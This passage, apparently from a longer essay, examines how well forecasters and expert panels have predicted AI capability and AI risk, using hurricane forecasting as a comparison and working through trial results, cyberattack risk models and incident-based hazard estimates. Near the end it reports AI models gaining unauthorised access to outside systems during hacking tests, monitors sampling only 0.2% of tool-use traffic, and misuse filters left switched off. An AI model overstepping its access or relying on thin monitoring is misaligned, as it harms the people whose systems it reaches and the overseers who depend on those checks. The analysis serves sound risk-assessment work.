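In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks for each of the next four years. A year later, he compared the first predictions with the results. The forecasters had expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but it scored 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. Their predictions were also too low for a broad test of knowledge, but too high for a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

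More recent forecasters could learn from that experience, but their forecasts were still too low. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. METR measured 12 hours within two months, and by November the best models had a horizon of about a working week, near the top of Cotra's range. *METR Time Horizons* had plotted a possible return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026, but in November the doubling time was still 3.6 months. One forecaster whom Mowshowitz cites had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

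Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of such forecasts in October 2026, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, mid-2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
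| Best score on a knowledge test (MMLU), mid-2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Resistance of image classifiers to tampering, mid-2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |
| Best score on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

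The FrontierMath forecast was Todd's own, and Todd was more bullish than most. The revenue forecast came from superforecasters.

Hurricane forecasts were too high after 2006 and too low after 2016. Forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low, which is a reason to raise the next one, but it is harder to determine by how much. The misses since 2025 share a cause, because nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress, so a dozen of them provide much less evidence than a dozen independent tests would. Company leaders came closest over these eighteen months, but adopting their view because of that record would be like choosing the RMS model that performed best from 2007 to 2018, just before it became the worst. Company leaders also have a financial interest in high expectations.

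Almost all of these forecasts concern scores or sales, and underestimating test scores is not evidence that people also underestimate harm. Naam's figures suggest the opposite error for real work, since the well-known *AI 2027* scenario implied task lengths more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google had observed. Forecasters can underestimate benchmark scores while overestimating their consequences. In Steinhardt's contest, the measure closest to safety, resistance to tampering, improved more slowly than expected.

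### What happens when people get AI help

A controlled trial measures the consequences of using AI, so researchers don't have to guess them. They randomly choose which people or tasks get AI help, so any systematic difference in the results comes from the AI.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

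The trial shows that people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. The programmers thought AI had cut the time they took by 20% when it had increased it by 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their gain by the same factor, the reported 12 becomes 8, which would still be a very large change.

The tools soon improved, and METR repeated the trial in late 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less. METR considered these results unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the time saved, because some participants were leaving out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

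A controlled trial can miss much of AI's benefit if participants keep out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 42, a saving of 30%, but if the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so this kind of trial is least reliable when the effect is largest.

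Researchers also use trials to study misuse. For its 2025 system card, a report on safety tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked small groups to write plans for a dangerous biological project. Groups using the model with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for groups with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of AI assistance with hands-on laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard procedures. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

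Those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five procedures. Pooling all five gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical procedure about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a clear hindrance) to 2.62 (a large gain). The record of hurricane landfalls also had too few cases to give a precise estimate.

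The two biology trials used different people, tasks and models, so the contrast between their results is only weak evidence. It is consistent with the gap between test scores and real work, and suggests that a lack of written knowledge was not the only obstacle for novices. But the laboratory trial ran in the summer of 2025. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months from then until November 2026, it grew about eighteenfold, and no one has shown that help from the newer models is as limited. Such trials take months to plan, run and publish, so developers have usually replaced the tested models by the time the results appear.

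### From capability to harm

For hurricanes, the chain runs from sea temperature to the number of Atlantic storms, then to landfalls and finally to damage. Forecasters could measure the first two, and the 2005 panel made its worst error in estimating how many storms would reach the coast. For AI, the chain starts with test scores, which researchers measure well, and then passes through several steps that they hardly measure.

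For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, set out the remaining steps as four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A capability test bears most directly on an attack's chance of success. Suppose a better model raises that chance from 10% to 12%, an increase of a fifth. If nothing else changes, expected damage also rises by a fifth. But the same model may draw in new attackers, let each one try more often and open up richer targets. If the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success each rise by a fifth, expected damage is multiplied by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07. A forecast based only on the success rate would miss more than four-fifths of the increase.

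Murray and colleagues estimated that AI increased the risk in seven of the nine kinds of attack they modelled, and that all four factors contributed. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, because AI risk modelling is a young field and their method has limitations. Human experts estimated AI's effect on the factors for only one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts produced the estimates at scale.

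Defenders also use AI, so damage can fall as capability rises, but defensive use can also cause harm. According to Linford, bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that rushed repairs of software flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. A list of dangerous capabilities would probably have left out this path to harm.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty. Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by listing the ways a reactor can fail and assigning a probability to each, which works when they can specify the failures in advance. General-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings, and their mistakes can be hard to spot, so any such list will be incomplete. Hurricane modellers did not have this problem because they knew the harm would come from wind and water.

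Hurricane modelers could also use the share of hurricanes that make landfall. That share was uncertain and seems to have changed, but anyone could calculate it because weather services publish both counts. For AI agents, OpenAI has published 19 cases, which are only part of the total, and the number of tasks they came from isn't public. If the 19 came from ten million tasks, the rate is about two per million, and ten times as many similar tasks would produce about 190 cases if nothing else changed. If they came from a billion tasks, the rate is a hundred times lower. Companies could publish the number of tasks, by type and by model, without revealing how they train their systems.

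## Expert elicitation of AI risk

Incident counts and capability tests do not measure most of the steps between a capable AI system and a serious harm. Researchers therefore ask people for numerical estimates, as RMS asked four hurricane scientists in 2005. Since 2022 they have used much larger panels, and they can now compare some of the estimates with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament and its scores

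The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a contest that rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy, but few changed their minds. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.1%.

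Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also asked about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. Four of them concerned AI, and this is the probability each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
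| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results reflect one surprise, the fast progress of language models, so they are not independent. Counted as a single result, they favour the specialists by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1.

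Outside AI, specialists' forecasts were less accurate because they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did much better than a typical individual and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes, for which the past was usually still representative.

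### A panel that answers every month

RMS asked its experts once a year at most. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute started in June 2025, puts new questions to its members every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

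The panel has underestimated AI progress, as the tournament did. In 2025 the median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 75% by 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026.

Even forecasts for the same year have quickly become outdated. In spring 2026, panellists predicted the longest software task that an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

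Monthly surveys also show that people revise their forecasts little. Nine months after the first survey, 264 panellists again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale whose levels represent increasingly important classes of technology. Experts raised their ratings by an average of 0.20 levels and superforecasters by 0.39.

One of the panel's best-known results was a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked for a forecast of how panellists would describe the progress made by then. titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that an answer to that question mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. The institute corrected its wording.

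In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the chance of a major AI-caused event, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts gave even odds that the event, if it happens by 2050, will come by 2035, which makes the chance by 2035 about 31%.

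A constant hazard of 4% a year from mid-2026 reproduces both figures. It gives

1 − e^(−0.04 × 24.5) = 0.62

by the end of 2050 and 0.32 by the end of 2035. The experts' forecasts therefore imply a hazard that hardly rises for 24 years, although the same panel expects AI to become far more capable. Some experts may think that defences will improve just as fast. Others may have spread the probability over the period without considering how the hazard would change.

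The institute also asked for forecasts, under slow and rapid scenarios of AI progress, of a catastrophe from AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe (median expert) | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
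|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarised this as a fivefold increase. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The overall estimate depends on how likely each scenario is. If there were only two scenarios and rapid progress had a 25% chance, the risk by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. At 75% it would be 8%.

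Some of the panel's harm forecasts can soon be checked. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. The FBI usually publishes each year's total the following spring.

### A condition that came true early

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the condition that AI models matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving. That condition was met within months, so the conditional forecast could begin to be tested.

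Most participants expected models to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

The two estimates show how unlikely the experts must have thought this was. Anyone's overall estimate is an average of the risk if the condition holds and the risk if it does not, weighted by the chance of each. If p is the chance that the condition holds and r is the risk if it doesn't,

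0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Even if r were zero, p could be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. A group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other, as one person's estimates do, but the panel clearly considered an early result improbable.

Taken literally, the forecast meant that the risk was now 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists later in 2025, their median estimate was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of the event. These were not the same people as the 68 on the first panel, and some may not have known about the test result. The test may also have meant less than the first panel had assumed. Experts who pictured a model passing it after 2030 probably pictured a system with many other abilities too, which the model that passed in 2025 may have lacked.

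The later survey was itself a test of the forecasters. It asked them to predict the 2025 laboratory trial in which novices with AI help did no better than novices with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions for the share of novices who would finish the core tasks:

| | Internet only | AI and internet | Difference |
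|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were the most accurate, which is true of their forecasts of success rates. On the effect of AI, though, the virologists' median forecasts were nearly as accurate. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do, with or without AI.

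Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That small change is reasonable, because only nine people finished the trial's core tasks. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial were to find a fivefold benefit from AI.

The first study also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-specialists to carry out one dangerous laboratory task. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their models harder to misuse and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen their orders. This forecast assumes that the safeguards work and that everyone adopts them, so it gives little information about safeguards that are only partly effective or partly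 adopted.

### Why the 2026 Delphi study gave higher numbers

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise, dividing probability among five levels of harm for the period to 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

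The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective measures, that estimate fell to 12%, and every risk stayed above 5%. The description of those measures was deliberately brief, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

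These numbers are hard to reconcile with the monthly panel's. Its experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major event, if one ever came, would come by 2031, so their implied chance of one by then is 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%. That figure covers every route to harm, and the threshold for a major event is only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for a single kind of risk.

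Different definitions explain part of the gap. The Delphi scale counts slow and intangible harms that are not events. Its thresholds for deaths and financial losses are also unequal. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American agencies use, a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Some experts may have had in mind catastrophes that meet only the financial threshold. People also tend to give higher totals when they judge the parts of a risk separately than when they judge the whole.

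The 24 figures can't be added together to get an overall chance of catastrophe, because that chance depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If all 24 tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the joint probability, and that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

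### Building an estimate from its steps

An expert's answer to a single question about catastrophe doesn't show the reasoning behind it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues break the question into parts that specialists can judge separately. They developed the method on cyberattacks.

The modeller first chooses scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The lists that Murray and colleagues used give 560 combinations, which they cut to a handful by keeping the plausible ones that resemble past attacks. This selection favours familiar attacks over new ones, a bias they accept because the estimates cover only the year ahead.

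The next step is to estimate the base rate, the risk without AI, from incident reports and statistics on past attacks. A specialist reviews each figure. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. This was a good check, but it involved only one person and one scenario.

The modeller then links risk to benchmark scores. For each step of an attack, the modeller picks about five test tasks of increasing difficulty and asks the experts how likely the step would be to succeed if each task in turn were the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve. Suppose an attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50% without AI, so that the whole attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% of the time. If the experts think a model that can solve up to the third task would raise the first two rates to 60% and 50%,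 the chance becomes 15%. When a developer releases a new model, the modeller only has to run the benchmark and look up the matching estimate.

This makes the estimate depend on capability instead of the date, much as AIR's warm-ocean catalogue depended on sea temperature. The experts' answers can therefore be applied to models released later. They stop being useful once models solve every task in the benchmark, because the scores no longer show whether a new model is more capable than earlier ones.

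Murray and colleagues collect the answers with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first write down their estimates alone, then discuss their differences and estimate again in private. The organisers combine the second set of estimates. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Asking for a range as well as a best guess helps reduce overconfidence. A computer then draws thousands of values from these ranges. Each draw uses one expert's answers throughout, so disagreements between experts remain visible in the result.

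Murray and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications that could make the total too low. They treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Their ranges also describe uncertainty about the average loss, so they can miss rare, very large losses, as insurers' rule of thumb did before Hurricane Andrew.

### Language models as simulated experts

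Specialists who know both AI and security can need up to a month of part-time work for one cyberattack scenario, so language models produced most of the estimates. Murray and colleagues gave a model five profiles of security specialists, such as someone who tests companies' defences by attacking them. They asked for a reasoned estimate under each and averaged the five.

The simulated experts could rank tasks by difficulty, and their estimates rose with more capable AI. Their estimates also agreed well with those of one of two groups of human experts. When two benchmarks measured the same ability, the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These results show that the estimates are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

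Comparing simulated experts with human ones gives more reason to doubt the method. Murray and colleagues found that the two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts predicted a smaller effect of AI on quantities such as the number of attackers, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts were also less uncertain, especially about more capable systems, for which there is the least evidence. Nobody has measured these quantities, so we don't know which group is right. But if the humans are nearer the truth, the method understates risk most for the most capable systems, which is where accurate estimates are most needed.

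Five profiles of one model share the same training data and probably most of the same errors, so they also can't stand in for five experts. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the question, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) for combining superforecasters with AI. A simulated expert could, for example, produce a first draft for people to correct. In the cyberattack study, one specialist checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

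### The flaws of the hurricane panel

The 2005 hurricane panel had five weaknesses that later exercises could have avoided. It had few experts, they relied on the same data, nobody scored them, RMS reduced their answers to an average, and RMS had a commercial interest in the result.

| Exercise | People | Compared with outcomes | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 hurricane panel | 4 | Not by RMS's procedure | Average |
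| 2022 tournament | 169 | 38 of 172 questions | Median of each group |
| Monthly panel | 339 experts, plus others | Some short-term questions | Median and spread |
| Biological-risk study | 68 | One condition, met early | Median |
| Delphi study | 272 | Not yet | Average spread over five levels |
| Cyberattack models | 9, for one scenario | Not yet | Combined range of all experts |

All but the cyberattack models clearly solve the problem of numbers. But a larger panel helps less when its members share data. If each expert's error has variance v, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n experts is

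v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their average forecast is 0.625 times that of a single expert with four experts, and 0.502 times with 272. The typical error therefore falls by only about a tenth. Every exercise has this problem, because the experts have all seen the same models, benchmarks and incidents. The forecasts of AI progress, which were nearly all too low, suggest that the correlation is high. The first round of the IDEA protocol at least records what people think before they influence one another.

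Scoring is the clearest improvement. The tournament and the monthly panel include questions that resolve within a few years, which Cooke's method would need. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so giving accurate forecasters more weight would hardly have changed the risk estimates. The later biological survey had a similar result. The 15 respondents who best forecast the trial put the epidemic risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, a small difference given that the middle half of all answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

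With answers that far apart, the choice of average matters far more than it did for RMS, whose schemes all agreed within a few percentage points. Suppose five experts put a yearly risk at 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, the ordinary average is 1.27%, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.21%. The highest is about six times the lowest, and all three are defensible summaries of the same answers.

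The monthly panel captures expert uncertainty best because it asks for each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and combines them into one distribution. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Averaging only the experts' best guesses discards both. The Delphi study reports a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for its highest risk, but that interval shows only how precisely the study measured the panel's average belief, so it would narrow with more experts even if they were all wrong.

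Unlike RMS, none of the sponsors sells a product whose price depends on the answer. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis. The bank has some interest in the subject, since the experts rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors, but it is not obvious which answer would benefit it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, helped fund the monthly panel. The more likely problem is the selection of questions, because organisations that worry about AI decide which ones to fund.

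### Why specialists and generalists disagree

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The way specialists were selected explains some of this gap. The tournament relied on volunteers, and many people who study extinction from AI entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious. Differences were much smaller in the monthly panel, which recruited people for their professional standing. Its superforecasters now give a higher chance of a major AI harm event than its experts do.

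Generalists also have reason to discount specialists' forecasts because specialists often overrate what their own field can do. Climate specialists expected cheaper hydrogen than superforecasters did, and virologists greatly overestimated what novices could achieve in a laboratory. A catastrophe also requires many things to go wrong in sequence. Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

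Specialists can answer that superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions that resolve quickly, where the past is usually a good guide, and that there is no historical record of systems that outperform people at most work. They can add that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the mathematics Olympiad medal that AI won three years later, and that someone who underestimates the pace of AI will probably also underestimate what it can do. Generalists reply that a medal is not a harm, and that in the one trial that measured people's practical success, AI helped less than nearly everyone had predicted.

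The evidence supports each side on a different question, but there is little of it for either. Specialists were better at forecasting AI capability, though the four results that show this share one cause. Superforecasters more accurately predicted what novices could do in one small trial, but they also overestimated the benefit of AI there.

Much of the disagreement may be about how fast AI will progress. In 2022 superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1%, and specialists put it at 12%. In 2026 the monthly panel's experts gave 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so the two earlier groups may have been assuming different speeds. The similarity of the figures could be a coincidence, since different people gave them. But superforecasters have since moved in the direction this explanation predicts. They raised their view of AI's impact by about twice as much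 as experts did, and they now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts do. If speed was the main disagreement, their estimates of catastrophic risk should have risen too. The institute could check by asking the same people the 2022 questions again.

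## How to revise an AI risk estimate, and who does it

An AI risk estimate describes the systems that existed when someone made it, so it needs revising as developers release better ones. The formula Jewson and colleagues used to combine old and recent hurricane years can do part of the revision, but it assumes that the rate jumped once and then settled, and AI systems keep improving. The first illustration below shows the different calculation needed for a hazard that rises every year. The incident counts in both illustrations are invented.

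### Illustration: what a quiet past is worth

Suppose that no AI agent has ever caused a certain kind of disaster, and that the hazard grows by a factor of g every year. Call next year's hazard h. Last year's was then h/g, the year before had h/g², and the expected number of disasters over the whole past is

h/g + h/g² + h/g³ + … = h/(g − 1)

Under the Poisson formula, the chance of reaching today without a disaster is e^(−h/(g − 1)). If the hazard had always been at next year's level, h, the chance of going E years without a disaster would be e^(−h × E). The two chances are equal when E = 1/(g − 1). A past without disasters, however long, therefore gives at most as much evidence about next year's hazard as 1/(g − 1) disaster-free years at a constant hazard would.

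If the hazard doubles every year, a record with no events, however long, counts as at most one year of exposure at the coming year's hazard. Half of that exposure comes from the last twelve months. Ten years without an event count as 0.999 of a year, and a hundred count as hardly more.

| Growth in hazard each year | Most that a quiet past is worth | Hazard it cannot rule out | Chance of a disaster next year at that hazard |
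|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 0.3 a year | 26% |
| 35% | 2.9 years | 1.05 a year | 65% |
| Doubling | 1 year | 3 a year | 95% |
| Tenfold | 40 days | 27 a year | nearly 100% |

The third column gives the hazard at which a record with no disasters would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. It equals 3 divided by the years of evidence, because e^(−3) is about 5%. These figures are not estimates of the hazard. Under doubling, a record with no disasters is compatible with both near-certain disaster next year and almost no danger, so a low estimate needs other evidence, such as tests showing that the systems cannot do the harm.

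The hurricane modellers were much better off. RMS raised its rate for major landfalls by about 35% in one step. If the true rate had jumped by that much in 1995 and stayed there, each earlier year would have had 1/1.35, or 0.74, of the new hazard, so the 95 years before 1995 would provide as much evidence about it as 70 years at the new rate. If the rate had instead risen by 35% every year, they would provide only as much as 2.9 years. Both calculations assume that the forecaster knows how much the hazard has grown. A forecaster who is unsure of the size of the step learns less from the old years, so the mixing formula gives them only 39% of the weight.

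The same calculation gives a rate from a few past incidents. If there have been three in ten years and the hazard doubled each year, the best estimate for next year is 3/0.999, or about three incidents, compared with a plain average of 0.3 per year.

AI developers sometimes cite a lack of past incidents as evidence that risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the catastrophic risk from the company's own models. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) unlikely in the newest ones. The claim is also based on the similar training of Anthropic's models, which is a reason to expect similar behaviour. But the company lists as a limitation that the relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

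A record with few incidents is even weaker evidence of low risk if little of the activity was monitored. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, lists how much internal traffic the company's monitors covered. They covered 0.2% of one class of traffic in which models used tools. If 100 harmful exchanges had occurred there, the chance that the monitors would have sampled at least one is 1 − 0.998^100, or 18%.

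### Illustration: mixing old and recent incidents

Now suppose that AI agents caused 2 recorded incidents a year for ten years and 8 a year for the last two. In the mixing formula, the noise is 8/2 = 4 for the recent years and 2/10 = 0.2 for the old ones. The gap is 6 and its square is 36. The weight on the recent years is

w = (0.2 + 36) / (4 + 0.2 + 36) = 0.90

and the forecast is 0.90 × 8 + 0.10 × 2 = 7.4 incidents a year. For hurricanes the weight was 0.61, although the recent period there had eleven years instead of two.

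The weight is higher because a fourfold jump stands out from the noise even in two years of data. The gap is 2.9 times its standard error, compared with 1.2 times for hurricanes. Noise inflates the squared gap, and correcting for this lowers the weight only to 0.89, whereas the same correction cut the hurricane weight from 0.61 to 0.32. Adding the old years reduces the typical error only from 2.0 incidents a year to 1.9, or 5%, while the old hurricane record reduced the hurricane error by 22%.

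That changes if someone knows why the count rose. Suppose that people used AI agents four times as much in the last two years and that each use was as risky as before. The forecaster can then multiply the old average by four, as Clark adjusted old hurricane losses for new houses, and gets 8 a year, the same as the recent average. Multiplying an average by four multiplies its variance by 16, so the variance of the old average rises to 3.2. With no gap between the periods, the weight on the recent years falls to 3.2/(4 + 3.2), or 0.44. Data on use lets the forecaster treat the old record as representative again, and its ten years count for more than the two recent ones.

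The formula also assumes that the new level will last. If the 16 recent incidents came as 5 in one year and 11 in the next, a forecaster who believes in a single jump still predicts 7.4. One who expects the same growth again predicts 11 × 2.2, or about 24.

### How the growth rate can mislead

A rise from five incidents to eleven is weak evidence of a trend, because Poisson counts this small vary a lot. The 95% interval for the growth factor runs from 0.76, a fall of about a quarter, to 6.3. Major US hurricane landfalls rose from three in 2004 to four in 2005. Growth at that rate would have brought about five in 2006, but there were none from 2006 through 2016.

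The number of known incidents can also rise because of how people search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of others. In August the company found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The count rose by a third although the models' behaviour had not changed, and the wider search makes the final figure much more believable than the first.

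Incident counts based on news reports can rise even if AI systems do no more harm than before. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes an entry titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), which records the publication of a risk report. If companies publish more such reports, the count will rise.

Capability trends rest on better data, but hazard may not follow capability. METR's time horizon has recently been doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. If hazard grew that fast, a past without incidents, however long, would count as only about 40 days without incidents at the coming year's average hazard. Yet novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained little or nothing from AI models that scored well on written tests. Many harms also require a motivated person, equipment and a target, and a better model does not supply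 all of these.

Hazard can also grow faster than capability. Suppose an attack has three steps and an AI agent has a 10% chance of completing each. The whole attack works once in 1,000 attempts. If the agent improves to 50% on each step, the attack works once in 8 attempts. A fivefold improvement on each step makes the attack 125 times as likely to succeed, and the earlier record would have contained almost no successful attacks.

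Safeguards slow the growth of the hazard. If better models double the number of attempted harms each year while safeguards cut the share that succeed by 30% a year, the hazard grows by a factor of g = 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 a year, and a quiet past counts as 2.5 years of evidence. If safeguards halve that share every year, g is 1, the hazard is constant and the whole record counts.

A forecaster who relies on safeguards has to know that they were on. According to ai.rud.is, the filters that block biological misuse were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for the outside contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models, covering about 133 million exchanges. The same setting turned off the log of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

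### A procedure for revising an estimate

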